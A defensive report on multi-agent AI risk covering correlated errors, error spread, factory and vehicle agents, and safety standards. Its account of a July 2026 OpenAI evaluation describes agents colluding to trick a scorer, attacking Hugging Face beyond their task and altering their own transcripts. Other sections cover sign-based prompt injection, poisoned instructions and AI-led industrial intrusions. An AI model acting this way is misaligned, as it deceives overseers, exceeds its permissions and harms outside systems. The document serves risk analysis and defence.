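*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies group failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people do not want them to, for example in a market. A fleet with one owner should mostly face miscoordination, because its robots nominally have the same goal. But the paper also lists seven risk factors that can cause failures largely regardless of goals. One of them, network effects, covers shared mistakes and errors that pass from agent to agent.

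### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose ten warehouse robots each judge whether a stretch of floor is dry, and each gets it wrong 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong together is

$$0.02^{10} \approx 10^{-17}$$

which is practically impossible. Now suppose all ten run the same model and use the picture from one ceiling camera. A puddle that looks like a shadow in that picture misleads every robot, so all ten can be wrong together 2% of the time.

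| | Independent errors | Same model, same picture |
|---|---|---|
| No robot is wrong | 81.7% | 98% |
| At least one is wrong | 18.3% | 2% |
| All ten are wrong | practically never | 2% |
| Average number wrong | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If three robots each make errors 2% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 0.12% of the time when their errors are independent, but 2% of the time when they share every error. An operator who tests the robots one at a time could not distinguish these cases, because each robot would show the same 2% error rate in both.

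Most fleets probably fall in between. Even if only a tenth of each robot's errors have a cause common to all ten, all ten will be wrong together about once in 500 decisions.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For questions that both models in a pair got wrong, it counted how often they picked the same wrong answer.

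| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. Accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, so two good models may be less independent than they appear. When a Llama model that accepts images and a related text-only model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. For two models from Google and Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, the figure was 99.9%.

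Some of this agreement may come from flawed test questions, as some of it did in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024). All 37 models in that paper missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. Every model chose the same wrong answer on one of these, and 36 of the 37 did on six more. The studies also used written questions, so they do not show how often two robots misread the same scene.

An operator can measure this directly by running two candidate models on the same recorded scenes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable ratio:

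$$\frac{\text{cases where both are wrong with the same answer}}{\text{cases where at least one is wrong}}$$

For two models that each err 2% of the time, the ratio is at most about 1% if their errors are independent and 100% if they always make the same mistake together.

Shared errors also make a model worse at checking another model's work. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, that model overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct. The effect was often larger for models from the same company.

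A different kind of sensor may add more independence than a second language model. For example, a moisture sensor in the floor would not mistake a puddle for a shadow. Hammond and colleagues also recommend introducing model updates gradually. If 20 of 200 robots receive an update first, a fault in it affects a tenth of the fleet. A faulty update sent to a whole robotaxi fleet at once could make every car halt at the same unfamiliar sign. However, gradual updates require the operator to run and test two versions for a while.

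### One agent's error becomes another's evidence

Suppose an inspection drone reads a pressure gauge as 8 bar when it shows 3. A second agent copies the reading into a shift report. A third agent finds both the drone's message and the report, treats them as independent sources, and stops the production line. Only the drone misread anything, but copying the reading made the error look better supported.

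Agents can also lose details when they retell information. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then answer factual questions about them. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is an old model and the style changes made the task harder, so a robot's status reports may lose less detail.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a single false claim spreads along a group's actual message links, without assuming random pairs as the earlier spread equation did. Here β is the chance that one colleague who accepts the claim convinces another agent in a given round. If $k$ such colleagues send messages to the same agent, the chance that it accepts the claim is

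$$1-(1-\beta)^k$$

With β = 0.3, one colleague succeeds 30% of the time and three colleagues 66% of the time. The formula counts the three messages as separate attempts, even if they all come from one misread gauge.

Early on, the error spreads if

$$\beta\rho > \gamma$$

where γ is again the recovery rate and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, which measures how strongly the links can amplify an error. If six agents all message each other, ρ is 5. If five agents exchange messages only with a central one, ρ is √5, or about 2.2. With β = 0.1, the first group needs a recovery rate above 50% per round to stop the growth, and the second needs about 22%. The test does not work for a one-way chain. There ρ is zero, but an error can still travel from the first agent to the last.

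Xie and colleagues tested six software frameworks for teams of agents by putting an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's standing instructions. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even though some teams included a reviewer. In the two frameworks with a central supervisor, an error that began with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

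These results probably overstate the danger of an ordinary slip, because models learn to rely on their standing instructions. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues put a bare false claim into an ordinary message. The claim usually reached the final result in no more than 12% of runs, though in one case the figure was 47%. When they presented the claim as company policy, it reached the final result in 85 to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks. That test simulated an attack, but an honest notice that is out of date can look just as official.

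They also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. A correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 contaminated rounds, and one at step 6 came after 3.9. But this measure only counts contaminated rounds before the correction, so it would rise with any delay. It shows how much work an operator may have to recheck, not whether the agents resist correction.

### When a group catches the error

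Groups also correct mistakes, especially when only one member has the wrong information. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested question-answering teams with six ways of connecting the agents and three models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when they put factual errors into the material that all the agents read, but by about 2 to 4 points when they gave the errors to only one agent.

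How the agents were connected made a large difference to some teams. With one of the smaller models, the shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8% when the agents were all connected, but only from 34% to 28% in a design with rounds of feedback. The largest model was the most accurate without added errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 percentage points when every agent received the same false material.

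Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six teams built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Performance fell by 23.7% in one-way chains, 10.5% in teams of equals, and 5.5% in teams where a higher-level agent compared several answers. The study did not test teams in which the higher-level agent was the faulty one. Together with the results from Xie and colleagues, these findings suggest that a supervisor can filter out workers' errors but may spread its own to everyone.

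The loss also depended on the type of work. It averaged 22.6% in programming but only 4.7% in translation, where a small error does not make the whole result unusable. The faulty agents' errors were deliberately hard to spot, so ordinary mistakes may cause smaller losses.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues then told the agents to challenge each other's messages and added an inspector to correct them. In two of the more vulnerable teams, these changes recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. Without faulty agents, teams scored about 5 points higher than a single agent on a 100-point scale.

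That advantage depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using the same tools and computing budget. A team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts. But every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning game where each step depends on earlier ones. Many robot tasks also have steps that depend on earlier ones. For example, a robot may have to clear an aisle before a truck can unload.

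A coordinator that checked the agents' work reduced the spread of errors but did not stop it. When agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, errors in their intermediate steps multiplied by a factor of 17.2. With central coordination, the factor was 4.4. Because these factors describe intermediate steps, they do not mean that 17 times as many tasks failed.

More discussion between agents does not necessarily correct more errors. According to *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026), debate does not consistently beat a simple vote, and earlier work found that a moderate number of links between agents can hold back errors while still passing on useful information. In the wet-floor example, it may be better for the robots to discuss only conflicting observations.

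When a group fails, the agent with the most obvious problem may not be the source. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent at a time and tried to identify it from the group's behaviour. Choosing the agent with the largest local change was correct in 43% of tests. Accuracy rose to 77% when they first subtracted the changes each agent had inherited from others. In a related test, restoring the instructions of the agent identified this way raised the team's accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of an intact team. An operator who replaces the robot that behaves most strangely may therefore leave the fault in place.

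### Coordination nobody planned

Suppose warehouse robots can add maintenance notes to a shared map. One robot writes that a charging dock is free, and others start to read and answer such notes. Although nobody gave them a wrong fact or a hostile instruction, they are soon reserving docks among themselves, and the fleet manager's charging schedule no longer matches when and where the robots actually charge.

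A much larger case occurred at OpenAI in July 2026, though it involved software agents in an evaluation, not deployed machines. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was testing the hacking skills of several models under reduced safeguards. A highly capable model for internal research was the main driver of the incident.

The fullest account of the agents' communication is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from the AI testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they all installed software through the same internal service. The service did not keep users' activity separate, so agents noticed traces of each other there. The ones that went looking had usually received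 a task that was impossible by mistake, and they were trying to find a way to cheat.

On the evening of 8 July, one agent used the service to set up a message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

At first, many agents asked for help with their own tasks, but they soon began working together to trick the program that scored the test. One agent acted as coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Others passed on parts of their assignments, and the group developed shared words for stopping work or claiming a job. This did not always prevent duplicate effort or conflict. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the rest.

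The agents then turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for information about the scorer. On 11 July, hundreds of them switched from other work to the attack, and about 700 took part in all. Of 533 agents that had already used the board for at least four hours, over 90% joined quickly. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but also mentioned helping the other agents. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and declined to take part, according to a copy of the investigation with readers' comments, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

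The agents never found a general way to trick the scorer during this period. METR's investigators think the group reached some milestones a single agent probably could not have, but they could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. This was closest to what Hammond and colleagues call collusion, since the agents cooperated in a test meant to assess them separately.

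The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators state that the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions. They found that agents had altered parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These were small tests, but they show why an operator needs logs that the agents cannot write to.

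CyberScoop's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the behaviour had first appeared earlier, in May, and that OpenAI considers it as much an alignment failure as a security failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and that the agents also reached other outside systems. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

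In this case, agents communicated through an ordinary service for installing software, which can serve as a channel between agents just as a shared data store can. Whether a warehouse fleet would organise itself in this way remains unproven, because robots with a short list of permitted actions have far less freedom than these agents had. An operator can give each agent its own storage area and set an alert for agents that read each other's entries without a reason. Letting an agent report that a job is impossible and stop also makes sense, because most of the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had been given a task they could not complete.

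## Factories

A factory machine that accepts only a few commands can still injure someone or spoil a day's production if it receives the wrong one. Operators therefore need to know whether each agent can start a machine or only give advice.

### What factories use in 2026

*Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications on industrial agents built around large AI models. It graded each system on a nine-step scale of technology readiness, which runs from basic principles to operational use. Sixty-six systems (75%) were at levels 4 to 6, which cover laboratory validation and demonstrations. Only eight (9.1%) reached levels 7 to 9. A system at level 7 can still be a prototype, so fewer than eight may be in service.

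The review is a rough guide to actual use because its literature search dates from September 2025 and companies that install agents often don't publish papers about them. It also excludes programs that only generate text, such as ordinary chat assistants for engineers.

Most of the agents were advisory. Of the 88 systems, 71 were meant at least partly to help users, while 23 had some part in control. Only three had agents that negotiated with each other, compared with about 42% of systems in an earlier review of conventional industrial agents. Henkel and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a typical system has few agents. Few factory systems so far therefore resemble the spread experiments, which used hundreds of agents.

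The word "agent" covers very different products. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks industrial agents on five levels, from a tool that searches documents on request to one that improves itself. It describes current applications as early and often tied to predefined workflows.

Some research systems can command machines. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes prototypes that connect language models to production equipment through digital twins, which are software copies of a machine's state and functions. The prototypes planned and carried out tasks but still needed people in safety-critical conditions. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) cites a system by Zhao and others that ran on a physical shop floor, where agents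 for individual machines negotiated over which machine should do a job. Köhle and colleagues also built their own design, with one agent per factory module.

| System | Grade | Can agents command machines? | What the agents share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse map by Yammine and colleagues | In research | No, fleet software plans the routes | A common store |
| Digital-twin agents by Xia | In research, prototypes | Yes, through the twin | The state recorded in the twin |
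| Shop-floor agents by Zhao and others | In research, on real machines | Yes | Messages in ordinary language |
| Module agents by Köhle and colleagues | In research, simulation only | Yes | Messages and a live record of the factory |

None of these is a group of multimodal agents running machines in routine production. A factory is more likely to have an assistant that reads manuals and maintenance logs. Such an assistant can still do harm if a technician follows its false advice.

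### One agent for each module

The October 2026 design by Köhle and colleagues, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, shows how a language model's output can reach a machine. They simulated a small demonstration line that puts five wooden blocks on a plate. Six modules stand around a hexagonal conveyor: a plate dispenser, two assembly modules, an inspection module, a recycling module that removes faulty blocks, and a delivery module.

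Each module offers a few functions, such as "insert a block", through OPC UA, a standard for communication with industrial machines. A small program called a tool server presents these functions to the language model. Agents message each other over MQTT, a standard in which programs publish messages under a topic and a central server, the broker, delivers them to subscribers. One command goes through four steps:

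1. Software adds a record of the factory's current state to the agent's input, including where each plate is, which belts are occupied and what the inspections found.
2. Another program removes the functions that make no sense in that state. An agent can't inspect a plate that nobody has loaded.
3. The model picks a function, and the tool server sends the OPC UA command.
4. The module acts, and a report of the result travels over MQTT to update the record.

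OPC UA carries the commands. MQTT carries the messages, the list of permitted functions, and the reports that make up the factory record.

Köhle and colleagues compared three ways to organise the agents. In the orchestrator version, the conveyor's agent directs six module agents. In the peer-to-peer version, the module agents pass plates along and notify each other, with no central agent. In the monolithic version, a single agent has every function in the factory. All three used Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, on a local workstation. The table shows the percentage of ten runs in which each version completed each order.

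| Task | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Monolithic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Five identical blocks | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2. Five different blocks | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3. Blocks from two modules, one rotated | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4. As task 3, with a magazine to refill | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5. As task 3, with one faulty block | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6. Two orders at once | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 7. One assembly module holds only faulty blocks | 20 | 90 | 100 |
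| 8. Assembly module reports success but inserts nothing | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| 9. Conveyor reports success but does not move the plate | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Average | 87 | 93 | 93 |

The designs performed almost the same on the ordinary orders but differed on the last three tasks, where the agents had to find a fault without an alarm or any programmed fault handling.

The orchestrator did best on the conveyor fault because its central agent had information on the whole transport network and rerouted the plate in the opposite direction. In the peer-to-peer version, that information had to pass through several agents. But the orchestrator failed eight of ten runs when all the blocks in one assembly module were faulty. It kept sending plates between that module and inspection for about 17 minutes without trying the other module. The single agent tried the other module in all ten runs.

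With ten runs per task, a gap of 10 percentage points on a task is a difference of one run. The averages also depend on the mix of tasks, so the orchestrator could perform best of the three in a plant with frequent transport faults. In the 2023 test by Chen and colleagues, agents without a planner completed none of their warehouse runs, while the peer-to-peer agents here completed 93%. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the older ranking doesn't hold in every factory.

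### Where a false message could become a movement

Köhle and colleagues tested how the system handles faults, but not attacks. They describe the design in enough detail to trace where false information could enter and what it might cause.

| Entry point | Possible result |
|---|---|
| The production order in the agent's instructions | The line builds the wrong product |
| A message that claims to come from another agent | A module loads a plate or the conveyor moves it |
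| A false report that a job is finished | The next plate goes to a place that is not free |
| The factory record | Several agents act on the same false position |
| The list of permitted functions | An agent tries a step at the wrong time, or cannot act at all |
| A direct OPC UA command | The module moves without any decision by an agent |

Several of these entries require only access to the MQTT broker or one compromised agent. In the peer-to-peer version, the software puts the sender's name in front of each message as plain text. This name is not reliable evidence of who sent the message unless the broker checks who may publish to each topic.

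In tasks 8 and 9, a module reported work it had not done, which resembles a false message from an attacker. The agents could find the fault by comparing that report with an inspection result or with the factory record. When Köhle and colleagues removed the record from the monolithic version, success fell from 40% to 20% on the conveyor fault and from 100% to 90% on tasks 7 and 8. These drops amount to only one or two runs, but it is plausible that removing the record would lower success. An attacker who falsified both the report and the record would defeat the comparison. A position sensor that reports over a separate connection, which the agents can't write to, would restore it.

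The modules' own controllers would reject a command that cannot be carried out, such as inspecting a plate when none is present. However, they may accept a command that is dangerous at that moment, such as starting the conveyor while a technician's hand is on it.

### Why the model has to stay outside the safety loop

Engineers calculate how far a protective device, such as a light curtain, must stand from a dangerous machine. The traditional rule is

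$$S = K \cdot T + C$$

S is the minimum distance, and K is the speed at which a person approaches. T is the time from detection until the machine has stopped, including the response times of the sensor, controller and brakes. C allows for how far a person can reach past the device before it reacts.

The usual value of K for a walking person is 1.6 m/s. If the machine stops within 0.3 seconds, the distance is

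$$S = 1.6 \times 0.3 + C = 0.48\text{ m} + C$$

If the total is 2 seconds because a language model has to approve the stop, the distance becomes 3.2 m + C. Every machine would then need almost three metres of extra space on each open side.

Two seconds is optimistic, because even on its fastest task the monolithic agent took 48 seconds to make 21 function calls, or about 2.3 seconds per call, including any time the simulation took to respond. A person walks 3.7 m in 2.3 seconds. The warehouse robots described earlier needed almost 12 seconds just to convert a video clip, during which a person could walk 19 m.

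A faster model would not solve the problem, because T has to cover the slowest case, and a busy processor or lost connection can delay a model's answer indefinitely. An engineer could add a timer that stops the machine if no answer arrives, but then the timer provides the protection. The formula also assumes that detection always leads to a stop, but a model might read a sign saying the area is clear and let the machine keep running.

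The light curtain should therefore connect to a safety controller that stops the machine without relying on the agent. The agent may request a lower speed or an earlier stop, but it must not be able to delay or cancel a stop, or restart the machine afterwards.

The current edition of the standard, ISO 13855:2024, replaced the 2010 edition and divides C into two parts:

$$S = K \cdot T + D_{DS} + Z$$

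$D_{DS}$ is the reach past the device, and Z covers other allowances, such as measurement error. The effect of a slow model is the same, because K·T has not changed.

### Booz Allen's intrusion tests

An intruder can also use AI to reach the machines directly. On 6 October 2026, the US consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published tests of such attacks in a mock factory. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the isolated laboratory contained hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a robot arm and a SCADA system, the software operators use to monitor and control a plant. The AI models received the network's boundaries but no technical documents.

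The models reached all eight objectives the company had set. In one run, a model was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the outer boundary. In another test, a model found the robot arm, took administrative control and moved it. The models mostly used the devices' normal commands and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could also have done. But they were much faster, and combined work that would normally take several specialists days.

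InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that firewalls, separated networks and protection software delayed or blocked some of the models' actions, and that in one test a local control setting prevented a motor from being started remotely. In other cases, the models found another method or route.

One gateway in the SCADA system had logged-in connections to 14 industrial devices, so anyone who controlled it could reach them all. The monolithic design by Köhle and colleagues has a similar weakness, because its single tool server offers every function in the factory. Giving each module its own server would limit what an intruder gains by taking over one server, although all the agents would still depend on one broker.

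The evidence has clear limits. Humans approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect. InfoCom, citing The Register, says that Booz Allen used two models and declined to name them. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the company chose the laboratory and the objectives, and that independent researchers would have to repeat the tests to show how widely the results apply. The model that took over an operator screen also reported that it could make the screens show false information, but no real operator was deceived. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest, since it sells industrial security services and promotes them alongside the laboratory in *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations*.

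In a separate study, the security company Frenos tested ten unnamed models on planning attacks against industrial systems, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, which relays an Axios report. The three most capable achieved complete success in 17.9 to 31.9% of attempts. The models only wrote plans, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts Booz Allen's results on real equipment.

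In May, the security company Dragos reported an intrusion into Mexican government networks in which an attacker used commercial AI to identify a water-sector system as a route to industrial controls, according to Help Net Security. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached those controls. A factory can't assume that its defenders would have more than 16 minutes to respond, so its most important protections have to work before they do.

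### What the plant has to provide

The safety controllers need their own hardware and connections, and agents must have no way to change their settings. An operator can test this by disconnecting the agents and their broker, then checking that every emergency stop and light curtain still works. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with Australian and other partners, lists bypassed safety processes as one risk of AI in industrial control. Another risk is drift, where a model of the process gradually stops matching the real plant. Drift triggers no alarm, which is a further reason to keep fixed limits outside the model.

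The network should be divided into zones, as set out in IEC 62443, the main family of standards for industrial cybersecurity. Each zone contains equipment with similar security needs, and traffic passes between zones only through defined connections, called conduits. Agents and their broker could have one zone, the machine controllers another and the safety system a third. A gateway that stays logged in to every controller undermines this separation, so the operator should list such permanent connections and close any that aren't needed.

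IEC 62443 also grades protection by the type of attacker it is meant to stop. Level 2 is meant to stop attackers with simple methods and general skills, and level 3 those who know industrial systems. If AI can supply that knowledge, as the Booz Allen tests suggest, a plant that chose level 2 because it expected attackers to lack it should reconsider.

Each command needs limits enforced by ordinary software, in addition to the message checks described earlier. A conveyor agent might have permission to move one plate by one position at a fixed speed, but not to change the speed. Repeated attempts also need a limit. In task 7, a rule to stop the job and call a technician after three failed inspections in a row would have ended the orchestrator's loop within minutes. The order would still have been incomplete, but the rule would have saved machine time and blocks. For a motor that could injure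 somebody, a switch beside the machine can block remote starts regardless of any commands sent over the network.

Köhle and colleagues suggest a more restrictive alternative, in which agents write a production program in simulation and an engineer approves it before it runs on real machines. Live messages between agents then can't trigger any action. But the factory loses the ability to work around an unexpected fault during production, which was the main reason to give agents control.

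Production records must stay reliable after an intrusion. If a line makes 120 parts an hour and an intruder has access to its settings and inspection database for 24 hours, the plant has 2,880 parts whose quality it can't prove, even if every machine works again. Restoring the agents' memory from a clean copy would not help, because the copy has no reliable record of conditions during the intrusion, such as oven temperature. A temperature logger that neither the agents nor the control system can write to might clear most of the parts. Without one, the plant has to measure or scrap them. Eurasia Review recommends that buyers and suppliers agree in advance which batches to hold back and who can release them.

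Stopping a machine can create a new hazard. Cutting the power to a gripper may drop its load, and a chemical process may overheat if its cooling pump stops. Machine engineers therefore distinguish between cutting power at once, braking before cutting power, and braking with the power left on. The designer has to choose one for each machine before an incident. Operators should have a separate control for withdrawing an agent's access, so that if they suspect the agent, they can let the ordinary program finish the cycle. That program needs instructions for handling a plate that is halfway into a module. According to Henkel and colleagues, most of the agent systems they reviewed did not demonstrate that they could keep working, or even lose function gradually, when a component failed.

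### Which rules apply, and when

Companies can adopt IEC 62443 voluntarily, though a contract or regulator may require it. The CISA guidance, published on 3 December 2025, is advisory. The European Union has three binding laws that apply in stages.

The Machinery Regulation requires that control systems withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, that machines record changes to safety-related software, and that an emergency stop not create additional risks. It also requires an outside body to assess certain safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning. Keeping the language model outside the safety loop should avoid that category. An operator who connects an agent to an existing machine has to check whether this is a substantial modification, because whoever makes one takes on the manufacturer's duties. It may be one if the agent creates a hazard that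 the manufacturer did not foresee and that requires new protective measures.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital parts, such as controllers and industrial software. Manufacturers must design them securely, fix vulnerabilities and report those that attackers are exploiting.

The AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), reports that an amendment postponed those duties, with an earlier date for uses the Act lists and a later one for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A maintenance assistant with no safety function may fall into neither category.

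| Rule | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | Available now, voluntary |
| Official guidance on AI in industrial control | Available now, advisory |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027, and the older Machinery Directive applies until then |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

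A machine bought this autumn can therefore arrive at the factory before most of these duties apply and stay in use long after they do. The buyer can write the later requirements into the purchase contract, especially security updates and a record of software changes.

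## Road vehicles

Unlike a warehouse robot, a car can't ignore all the printed text on its route. It has to obey a "Road closed" board that workers put up an hour ago and ignore an advertisement with the words "Turn right". Covering all text in the image, which worked best on the sorting table, would make a car miss the road closure.

### Obeying the right sign

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call this problem trust boundary confusion. Most attack studies, including CHAI, measure only whether a model follows hostile signs, but theirs also measures whether it follows helpful ones.

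Each model received an order from its user and an image with a short text added to it. Some texts were legitimate warnings, for example that a microwave was out of use, while others tried to change the task. The model then wrote a plan, and it counted as following the text if the plan was closer to the text's goal than to the user's order. The test had 250 cases of picture editing and 100 of a robot handling household objects, but none of driving.

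The table shows the percentage of texts that each model followed, apparently in the picture-editing task.

| Model | Misleading, no defence | Helpful, no defence | Misleading, with defence | Helpful, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 65.0 | 0.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5 | 45.3 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 98.0 |
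| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 90.0 |
| InternVL3 8B | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 38.0 |

Without a defence, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-VL followed no misleading text, but they also ignored nearly every warning. A test with only misleading text would rank them as the safest. Poor reading doesn't explain the ignored warnings, because most of the models found the text in over 80% of images when asked to look for it.

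Chang and colleagues write that misleading texts influenced most models more than helpful texts did. In these figures, that is true only of Claude. The robot task, which they describe as the more vulnerable of the two tasks, may explain the difference.

Their defence splits the work into three calls to the model:

1. The first call lists every text and symbol in the image.
2. The second compares that list with the user's order and a set of safety rules, and labels the text helpful or misleading.
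3. The third writes the plan. If the label is "helpful", it follows the text and drops the user's order. If the label is "misleading", it ignores the text.

Neither of the first two calls was enough on its own. With only the list, Gemini followed misleading texts 36.0% of the time, up from 5.5%. With only the judgement, Gemini and Claude followed almost no warnings. In a test with GPT-4o, a simpler filter that treated all text in the image as hostile blocked every warning as well as every misleading text.

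Even with the full defence, DeepSeek-VL missed 62% of real warnings, and Qwen and InternVL missed about one in ten. According to the paper's summary, the defence preserves more than 95% of helpful cues, but only four of the seven models in the table reached that level. The third step also adds a risk, because a hostile sign labelled "helpful" takes over the whole plan. The defence did poorly against faint pixel changes computed for one particular model. These still succeeded against Qwen in 34 to 56% of cases, though they hardly ever worked on GPT-4o.

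Chang and colleagues tested driving on two edited street scenes. Without the defence, the model turned right because of a billboard in one scene and drove on towards a "Road Closed" sign in the other. With the defence, it responded correctly in both. This is encouraging, but it does not show how often the defence would fail in traffic.

Robotaxis (driverless taxis) already have trouble with legitimate instructions. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three robotaxis from Alphabet's company Waymo drove into a freeway construction zone on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city that had them. It then recalled its cars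 to fix how they handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic, according to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Neither report ties these failures to a language model.

### Corrupted instructions inside the car

Driving models also receive text from inside the vehicle, either as standing instructions that software sends with each image or as speech in the cabin. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested driving systems with damaged or hostile versions of this text. The systems had to predict the car's path over the next few seconds in 5,689 recorded frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset.

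The "hostile text" attack changes the model's instructions directly, so an attacker would need access to the car's software or to a channel that feeds text into it, and couldn't do it with a printed sign. The other two tests in the table need no attacker. One adds a confusing conversation between passengers, and the other deletes words, as a faulty connection might. An output counts as invalid if it contains no usable path.

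| System | Invalid with hostile text | Invalid with cabin conversation | Average path error, normal → words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM | 12% | 2% | 0.69 → 0.80 m |
| OpenEMMA | 44% | 51% | 0.95 → 1.06 m |
| RoboDriveVLM | 51% | 0% | 0.39 → 1.35 m |
| RoboDriveVLM with adaptation | 0.6% | 0% | 0.39 → 0.67 m |

The invalid outputs are less dangerous than the deleted words, because ordinary software can detect a missing path and start a controlled stop. With words deleted, RoboDriveVLM still returned a usable path every time, but the paths were worse and its collision rate rose from 0.14% to 0.63%. A format check would not catch these worse paths.

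The collision rates exclude invalid outputs, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean safer driving. DriveVLM's rate fell from 0.29% to 0.22% under the hostile text, probably because some of its worst cases became invalid and were excluded.

The adaptation in the last row briefly retrains the model on 32 samples from the test itself, so it may not help against an attack the car hasn't encountered before. Liao and colleagues also rebuilt DriveVLM and OpenEMMA on the same base model as their own system, so the figures don't measure any manufacturer's product. Because the frames are recordings, a bad path never changed the frames that followed.

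### Where language models drive today

Driving companies use language models to steer, interpret unusual scenes, prepare training data and talk with passengers. The table draws on the companies' own papers and announcements from 2024 to early 2026, and their products may have changed since. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in images and text and outputs a movement.

| System | Job of the language model | Grade |
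|---|---|---|
| Waymo's robotaxi software | Interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle | In service, by Waymo's description |
| Waymo's EMMA | Writes the car's path as text | In research |
| Li Auto's VLA driver | Steers, and accepts spoken requests such as "slow down" | In service, with a human driver in charge |
| Nvidia's Alpamayo | Explains a decision and plans the path | On trial, and used to train smaller models |
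| Wayve's LINGO-2 | Drives and comments on its driving | On trial |
| Grok in Tesla cars | Talks with passengers and sets destinations | In service |

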